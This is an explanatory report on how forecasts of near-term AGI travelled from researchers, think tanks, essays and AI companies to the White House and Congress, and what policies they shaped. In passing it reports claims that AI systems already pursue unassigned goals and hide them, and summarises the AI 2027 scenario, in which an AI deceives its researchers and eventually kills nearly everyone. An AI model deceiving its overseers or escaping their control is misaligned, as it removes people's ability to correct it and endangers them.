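# How forecasts of near-term AGI reach policymakers, and what they cause

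## What a short AGI timeline claims, and how it becomes an argument for policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers have long disagreed about when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the US policy research organisation RAND, found that their estimates have moved much earlier over the past five years, from around the middle of the century to the 2030s by several methods. Since about 2021, such forecasts have passed from researchers and company leaders to White House staff and legislators, mainly in the United States. Some people credit the forecasts with new government work on AI safety, while others blame them for a faster race with China or think they have mostly helped the AI industry.

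A "timeline" is a forecast of when AGI or some similar capability will arrive. A careful timeline gives a probability by a date, such as a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Someone with "short timelines" thinks AGI is likely within a few years, usually before about 2030. An urgency narrative adds that government must act now because AGI is near. This argument does not settle whether government should act for safety or for speed.

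### What would arrive

Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, even inside one company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a scale (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-wrote, plans for "Exceptional AGI", which matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults, rather than the typical person, on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

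Superintelligence is a stronger term than any of these, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The word has become harder to use because an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed US federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained the change in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term AGI and defines its milestones by what a company would do. The earliest is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds two more. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would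 rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

These distinctions move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and when they would have taken over all human labour. The median answers were 69 years apart. Rewording a question while keeping the same definition shifted the answers by another ten to fifteen years.

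### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

The best-known short timeline in Washington belongs to Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a Senate subcommittee an estimate of when AI companies will automate their own research. By late November, about six weeks later, he had moved to an earlier date. He gave it in a conversation with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects much slower progress, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Legg's estimated probability of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 had also risen, to 65%, according to a November 2026 item on the news site Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. In another of Patel's interviews, Paul Christiano, who used to run AI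 safety work at the US AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave odds on a more drastic outcome (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

| Who, and when | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, September 30, 2026 | AI that does the whole AI research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo in Patel, November 27, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
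| Lifland and colleagues, November 10, 2026 | AI that could automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Legg, November 25, 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |
| Christiano in Patel, November 16, 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without any slowing down |
| Erdil in Patel, November 27, 2026 | "Full automation", which Patel's summary does not define | Median 2040 |
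| Grace survey in Sarma and colleagues | Machines that outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| Grace survey in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Much of the November shift in forecasts came from one document by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February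 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The 2027 dates therefore depend heavily on one estimate of the speed-up, which outsiders can't check well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. It adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the 2027 dates lose much of their support.

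METR's other November result is a trend, not a forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person needs. It doubles about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Getting a date from this requires picking a threshold and assuming that the trend holds. If it does, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours in 2.6 doublings, reaching it in September 2027, and to a working year of 2,000 hours in 6.2 doublings, reaching it in about October 2028. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, and that possibly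 no finite value would do.

The trend also covers only part of what researchers do. In the same METR update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times Google's. This is a strong objection to reading a date straight off the chart, but a weaker one to the November forecasts, which rely mainly on METR's estimate of research speed.

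### How a probability turns into a date

Kokotajlo told the Senate there was about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. A senator who heard this might say in a speech the following week that experts expect AGI in 2028.

The senator's speech leaves out half of the forecast, because a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is also a 50% chance that it arrives later or never. The speech also names a single year, while the forecast covers the 27 months from the hearing to the end of 2028. If, for simplicity, the chance of arrival is the same in each month until AGI arrives, the monthly chance *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)^27 = 0.5, so *p* is about 2.5%. The chance of arrival in the 15 months before 2028 begins is then 1 − 0.5^(15/27), or 32%, which leaves 18% for 2028 itself. On the same assumption, there is a 27% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030. A forecaster who thinks the monthly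 chance is rising would give 2028 more than 18%, but never more than 50%.

The speech also describes the wrong kind of AI. Kokotajlo was talking about AI that automates AI research, which might come well before AI that can do most other jobs. It also replaces "I personally would guess" with "experts expect".

An official writing a budget who hears "50% by the end of 2028" has to weigh the consequences of being unprepared against those of preparing for something that doesn't come, while one who hears "AGI in 2028" is given only a deadline. If 2029 begins without AGI, the second official will probably conclude that the forecasters were wrong, even though they gave this outcome even odds.

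A probability can turn into an expectation without anyone acting in bad faith. Asked when AI research will be fully automated, Kokotajlo told Patel that it might be 2028 or 2029 but was "slightly more likely than not in 2027". In his introduction on the same web page, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo does think that superintelligence would probably follow quickly, and he had co-signed the 35–65% estimate for expert-beating AI before 2028. Still, even after discussing the subject with Kokotajlo for well over an hour, Patel had turned a roughly even chance of one milestone into an expectation of a later one.

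Forecasts also lose their conditions as they become arguments for policy. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That assumption may be the most useful part of the forecast for a legislator, because it implies that government could change the date.

### Three claims in one argument

Policymakers usually hear a short AGI timeline alongside the claims that progress after AGI will be sudden and that whoever reaches AGI first will keep the lead. People can accept any one of these three claims and reject the others.

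A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI in months or a few years. People who expect one usually point to automated AI research. In the strongest version, as Erdil described it to Patel, computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed, but AIs use them more efficiently to build better AIs, which do the same in turn, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Each round makes the automated researchers more capable but also uses up the easier discoveries, and if the second effect is larger, the process slows down. Erdil gives a runaway loop a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

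Shah and colleagues treat these questions as separate assumptions. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and that automated research will then accelerate progress. But they assume that capability will rise without large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort put in. If so, progress could be very fast in calendar time and still pass through intermediate stages that engineers can test.

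A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to give one state or company lasting dominance over all others. Gaining one takes more than a fast takeoff. A lead of a few months has to become enormous before rivals catch up, rivals must be unable to copy the result, and the winner has to control what it has built. Some of the people with the shortest timelines doubt that rivals could be kept from copying it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and maybe the model itself. Christiano gave Patel the same warning about superintelligence.

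Each uncertain step in the chain also makes the whole story less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028, a 60% chance that a fast takeoff then follows, and a 30% chance that the leader then keeps its lead. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. That may well be enough to act on, but a speaker who presents the three claims as one encourages the audience to think the whole story is as likely as its first step.

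### One date, four conclusions

Hold the forecast fixed at 50% by the end of 2028. What a government should do about it depends on what else it believes.

Kokotajlo argues that a short timeline is a reason to slow down if progress will be sudden and nobody yet knows how to control the result. His reasons are that AI systems already sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them and hide it, and that if AI automated the research, humans would depend on AI-written explanations of it. He recommended to the Senate cutting AI research's share of computing power from around half, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, to something like 10%. The possibility of theft strengthens the case for slowing down, because a rival could steal the dangerous system that hurrying produced.

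The conclusion reverses if the argument rests on a lasting lead instead of the control problem. If the first country to reach AGI dominates all others, and its rival will not stop, then every month of delay helps the rival. This is race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country must win. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is the best-known version. The argument implicitly assumes that the winner stays in control of its AGI, which Kokotajlo denies.

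Someone unsure how suddenly AGI would arrive, or how much a lead would matter, may still want to be ready. Shah and colleagues favour safety measures that developers can add quickly to current training methods, because there may not be time for more elegant ones. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for a range of futures, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want governments to set triggers for rethinking their plans, for example when AI automates more than half of AI research.

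A government can even accept the date and do very little about it. If progress after AGI is gradual and rivals soon catch up, the technology will spread through offices and hospitals over years, and governments can respond to what they see. Sarma and colleagues accept a limited form of this argument. They think workforce policy can follow observed effects on jobs, and that investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about timelines. Doubt about a fast takeoff doesn't have to lead to inaction, though. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, but agrees with Kokotajlo that society needs a serious plan.

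### Safety investment and race acceleration

Safety investment and race acceleration are the two kinds of government action that matter for judging what the forecasts have caused. Safety investment means public money, staff, rules or commitments intended to prevent harm from advanced AI. One example is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Race acceleration means public money, deregulation or trade restrictions intended to speed up one side or slow its rival. It includes US export controls, which limit sales to China and some other countries of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

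The same measure can serve both safety and competition with China. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and research secrets from theft. Public funding for that protection would keep others from stealing a dangerous system and let a company slow down without losing its position. It would also preserve an American lead, so an official who cared only about beating China could approve the same funding.

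## How essays, think tanks and advisers brought the forecasts into the White House

Some of the people who brought concern about advanced AI into the White House wanted both to make the technology safe and to stay ahead of China. Jason Matheny had worked on both. He researched threats to human survival at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and later became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He also worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government on competition with China. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and held several senior posts there until June 2022.

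Job moves like these are easy to document, but it is much harder to prove that the person brought a forecast with them. It therefore helps to distinguish documented links, which rest on official records or the words of someone directly involved, from reported links, which rest on a journalist's or critic's account, and from links inferred only from timing or shared employers.

### From the commission to the White House staff

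Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the technology industry. In 2021 the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. An official could support all of these proposals without having a view on when AGI would arrive.

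Export controls on advanced chips followed in October 2022. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work on them to a few people, including Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had overlapped at CSET and at the White House's science and technology office. Chhabra and Buchanan became technology advisers in the White House.

Their part in the controls is therefore reported rather than documented, but there are records of one of the hires. Matheny brought Buchanan from CSET into the White House to help develop AI policy, according to freedom-of-information records in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny used a law that lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so CSET's donors do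 not seem to have paid for his White House work. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

Transformer also says that fear of AGI, and of what would happen if China got there first, partly drove the 2022 controls. This is an inference, and the timing is some evidence against it. The administration issued the controls a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by Transformer's own account, key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after that release. The ideas of short timelines, a fast takeoff and a decisive strategic advantage then became popular together in Washington. Officials may have adopted the controls because of more ordinary rivalry with China and found a stronger reason for them later.

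### Open Philanthropy's money and the Horizon fellows

Most of CSET's early money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to decide how to do the most good, and has long funded work on the catastrophic risks of future AI. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder.

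The foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. In the spring of 2023 it gave RAND, where Matheny had become chief executive, $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, both to spend as he saw fit. It also gave several grants to the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

In 2022 Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create. Horizon covers the salaries of technology specialists who work for up to two years in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the first two cohorts at 15 and 20 fellows. By October 2023 current and former fellows were working at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. According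 to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for potential donors, everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service.

The strongest evidence that this network shaped a presidential decision concerns Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Section 4 required developers of powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding to know RAND's role. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it. He also cited a POLITICO report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

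Cruz is a hostile source, who in the same letter accused the administration of using AI rules to censor Americans. But he and RAND disagree only about how much RAND wrote, so its involvement is close to documented, while the extent of it is reported. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks earlier. That overlap is limited evidence of RAND's influence, because Alstott and the order could both have drawn on proposals already going around Washington.

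### POLITICO's criticism and the replies

The best-known criticism of the network appeared in POLITICO two weeks before Biden signed the order. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called this a conflict of interest, since fellows could help write AI rules while their funder had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the fellowship hid where its fellows were coming from.

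AI researchers were more worried about the network's priorities. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, thought that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Several experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported government licences for advanced AI, which Raji expected to entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written a 2022 White House blueprint for AI rights, feared that Congress would give AI only one short burst of attention and spend it on the wrong problem.

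Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Bordelon that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Horizon's funder, Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He denied that money motivated the foundation or its grantees, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and help start-ups. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND's spokesman said its guidelines stopped funders from influencing its findings.

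Bordelon found an August 2022 document that complicates part of this reply. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the document doesn't prove that anyone screened applicants for their beliefs, but it does suggest what kind of applicant the funder hoped to attract. The critics and the fellowship's supporters agreed that the network had grown because so few staff in Washington understood the technology.

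The grants and job placements are well documented, but it is less clear that they spread forecasts of near-term AGI. Bordelon's article is about a preoccupation with catastrophic risk, and people can worry about an AI catastrophe without expecting one soon. The fellows may well have led officials to expect AGI earlier, but that is an inference from who paid them and what the funder cared about.

### What the three essays asked for

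In 2024 and 2025 the forecasts also reached Washington in three long pieces of writing, each of which had a date in it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He estimated that the computing power used to train models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, which together would raise effective computing power about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He therefore expected another leap by 2027 like the one from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He thought this would make AGI plausible by then. Hundreds of millions of copies could then do AI research, he argued, and make a decade of progress in a year or less.

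According to Transformer's summary, Aschenbrenner argued that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, that the survival of the free world was at stake, and that the United States needed a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to win. He also wanted much tighter security at AI labs and expected the government to eventually run its own AGI project.

Several of Aschenbrenner's predictions have held up. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a list from The New Yorker: spending on AI infrastructure to rival the US defence budget by 2027, Chinese spying on AI companies, trouble for traditional software firms, and AI that outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. This is an impressive record for a 2024 essay. But his demands on government depend on the claim that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others, and none of these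 successes tests that claim.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* later in 2024, mainly to describe what could go right. He avoided the term AGI and wrote about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Running as millions of copies, he wrote, it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. Experiments, clinical trials and laws would still take time, so he did not expect everything to happen at once.

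Amodei's main request to government, in a passage on peace and democracy, was for an "entente" in which allied countries would build up their AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer, authoritarian countries could then either accept liberal democracy in exchange for a share of AI's economic benefits or face a superior AI-equipped military. Amodei credited the strategy to a RAND draft, so ideas also moved from think tanks to the heads of AI companies.

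*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on April 3, 2025, follows a fictional American company month by month as its AI systems take over programming and then research. China steals one of the models and stays only months behind. When the company's researchers find signs that their best system is deceiving them, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee decides not to, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and switches to systems that people can monitor, and humans survive.

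Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy. The year in the title was their single most likely date, and their median dates were somewhat later. They made no direct requests of government. Even so, most readers would probably see the slowdown as the right decision, though the scenario makes it a hard one by putting China so close behind.

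### What Buchanan said after leaving office

The best evidence that a senior White House adviser came to believe in short timelines is a March 2025 interview, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025). Klein spoke to Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, who had called Klein after leaving office to warn about what was coming. Buchanan expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He disliked the term AGI and wasn't sure that anything would quite meet the usual definition within four years, but he expected something like it.

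Buchanan credited this belief to trend lines he had followed in the White House, where he had no company to promote. He said AI companies had told the administration that a very powerful technology was coming much sooner than the government thought, and that the government should get ready. In his experience, they did not lobby for particular policies. The closest they came to a specific request was for energy, because they wanted to build in the United States and had trouble getting enough power. In his last days in office, Biden signed an order to speed up the building of data centres and their power supply.

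The companies' forecasts therefore reached the White House directly, as Buchanan, who received them, has confirmed. This weakens the idea that officials needed a think tank or an essay to hear about short timelines. Buchanan mentioned *Machines of Loving Grace* as an account of AI's benefits that the administration could largely agree with, but he said nothing about its plan for an entente. Aschenbrenner's essay did not come up.

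The interview is less useful for explaining particular decisions. Buchanan defended the chip controls as a way to slow China down and gain a lead, which he wanted the United States to use for safety and for coordination, possibly with China. That argument fits a short timeline well, but he made it more than two years after the first controls. He also told Klein that the trend was clearer in 2025 than it had been in 2023 and 2024. How near he thought AGI was in October 2022 can only be inferred.

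Buchanan also denied that the companies had asked for the safety-test reporting in Biden's 2023 order. He said they never knew it was coming and some of them disliked it. His account is compatible with RAND having drafted parts of the order, since RAND is not an AI company. However, Buchanan is a former official and was defending his own administration's record.

Klein complained that people told him the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, then became vague when he asked what to do about it. Buchanan replied that someone could see the technology coming without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. When Klein pressed him about jobs, Buchanan said that officials had talked to economists, but that serious action would need Congress and that they did not expect the problem to arrive during Biden's term. Believing the forecast had not produced a policy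 on jobs, and Buchanan described the discussions as more of an intellectual exercise.

### What Vance said about a pause

Vice President JD Vance sounded hostile to this line of thought when he took office. In February 2025 he told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might just want to crush their competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

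Three months later the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance about AI during an interview in Rome, and he volunteered, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on" (Douthat, 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Vance named neither the paper nor its author, but Douthat's previous guest had been Kokotajlo, who was there to talk about *AI 2027*, so the paper was almost certainly that scenario.

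Vance read the scenario but did not come to share its view of the economy. He compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left the United States with more bank tellers than before, and he agreed with Douthat that he was forecasting a relatively slow pace of change. He was more worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots and about AI destroying cybersecurity. People can have these worries without expecting AGI soon.

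Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race as an obstacle. Vance answered that he didn't know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He also said that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Pope would.

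People who worry about losing control of AI have read this answer in opposite ways. Some think the scenario failed. Kokotajlo and colleagues may have hoped that the White House would start to take a pause seriously, but they gave the vice president a vivid picture of a pause that China might exploit. On this view, Washington will always choose beating China over slowing down, so the scenario may even have hardened officials against milder rules.

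Others think it was a remarkable success for a single piece of writing. American officials had treated AI as a contest with China for years before 2025, and they usually responded to any new technology by trying to go faster. But when the vice president was asked about pausing if AI escaped control, he did not dismiss the question. He objected that China might not pause as well, which leaves room for a pause that both countries could verify.

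The second reading seems to fit the answer itself better. "I don't know" is quite different from what Vance said in the Paris speech, and he didn't need the scenario to bring up China because Douthat's question already had. But later events fit the first reading better. In September 2026 Vance rejected calls to slow AI development and called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). But he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would deal with the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, as IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, when the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies, he praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order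 and industry accord*). The scenario may have made a pause easier to discuss in 2025, but it had not led Vance to support one.

### The shorter route of 2026

By 2026 the head of an AI company could take his case directly to the White House chief of staff. On April 17 Amodei met Susie Wiles, who then held that post, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The immediate reason was a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was fighting the decision in court, and a Trump adviser told Axios that the matter had gone up to Wiles so that she could hear Amodei out.

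The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Wiles as having run AI policy for eight months. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that she had not usually dealt with AI day to day, but was receptive when Bessent worried about what Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, could do to the financial sector. Bessent had become the administration's contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. In October, Trump put Bessent and Vance on his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

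These links come from news reports, and Axios relied largely on unnamed sources. They are good evidence that AI companies had access to the people in charge, but much weaker evidence that AGI forecasts had persuaded those people, some of whose colleagues openly rejected the idea that AGI was near. Bessent was reportedly worried about what a model Anthropic had already built could do to banks.

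## How the forecasts reached Congress, and how many members believe them

Congress heard the forecasts at public hearings, so the dates witnesses gave and members' responses are on record. The main early series was held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) analyses all six of its "Oversight of AI" hearings.

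### The Senate hearings of 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Altman said he hoped OpenAI's tools would "one day" help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that its current systems couldn't. He said his worst fear was that the industry would do the world serious harm.

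The July witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell put the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. Blumenthal thought that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", or about mid-2025. In late 2026, forecasters still placed it in the future.

Bengio and Russell, two of the witnesses, had signed an open letter that spring asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Blumenthal accepted a very short timeline but rejected the pause they based on it. He told the hearing that he didn't think a pause would happen, because AI had set off a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement.

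Leach went through about 15 hours of testimony, marked passages of one to six lines, and grouped them into themes. Industry witnesses and senators both kept saying that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development, and that American companies were building it in line with American values, in competition with China. Leach calls the last theme "AI nationalism" and argues that the three together made strict rules look either impossible or unpatriotic.

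Leach also noticed that senators tended to drop the industry's qualifications. Altman had said that his systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but at the July hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". People similarly drop the conditions attached to short timelines when they repeat them.

The study is less convincing on who influenced whom. Leach writes that the industry supplied these ideas and senators took them up, but in some of the examples a senator raised the idea first. Senator Cory Booker said in the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and William Dally of Nvidia, the industry witness who used the same image, did not testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised the danger of Chinese AI in the first hearing, before the industry witnesses whom Leach quotes on that subject had testified. Senators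 had already been worrying about China for years.

The numbers are also a little inconsistent. Leach counts 21 witnesses in one place and says in another that ten of sixteen were industry representatives. In the full list, only eight of the 21 came purely from the technology industry, although 13 had some past or present tie to it. Leach does not report how often each theme came up, so the study is better evidence that senators and companies shared a vocabulary than that the companies had persuaded anyone. Leach also regards AGI as hype, but the description of the hearings doesn't depend on that view.

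### Doubts in 2024

By the spring of 2024, some of the members who knew most about AI had become less alarmed. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, said in 2023 that the most advanced systems left him "freaked out". A year later, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he said that being scared of frontier models was not enough reason to legislate, and he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

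Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, said in April 2024 that requiring licences for frontier AI was "the wrong path", and that his colleagues had become "much more realistic". He thought AI could have very serious consequences, but not "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

Obernolte said this after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, who were lobbying against strict rules and arguing that they would hand America's lead to China. The lobbyists may have talked him out of his fears, but he has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and could have reached the view himself. He was rejecting a particular policy and a particular catastrophe, and neither remark was about when AGI would arrive.

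### Former insiders, September 2024

Blumenthal's subcommittee held another hearing on the subject on September 17, 2024, this time with witnesses who had left the industry. They were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI's research staff; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris of Berkeley.

Toner told the senators that the biggest gap between insiders and the public was over AGI, which the leading companies were treating as "an entirely serious goal". She said many leading figures in AI thought AGI could, at worst, cause human extinction. Saunders thought AGI might arrive in as little as three years, according to an opinion article in TIME that argued for regulation. He also said he and hundreds of other employees could, for long periods, have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced systems.

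Hawley found these witnesses easier to believe than company executives because they had less of a stake in "painting that rosy picture". Blumenthal said that AGI was no longer 10 or 20 years off and that the latest prediction was "one to three years". Saunders thought three years was the earliest plausible date, while Blumenthal gave it as the upper limit, though Blumenthal may also have had other forecasts in mind.

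### The China committee, June 2025

In June 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held the next hearing to take AGI seriously, titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Mark Beall, who works on AI and national security; and Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy.

Clark told the committee that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. That period has begun and will end in the first months of the next Congress. Clark said America had to win the race and also get safety right. Beall described two races, a familiar one with China for military and economic advantage and another to superintelligence, which everyone might lose no matter who finished first. Mahnken was mainly concerned with staying ahead of China,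 and warned that too much emphasis on safety could slow America down.

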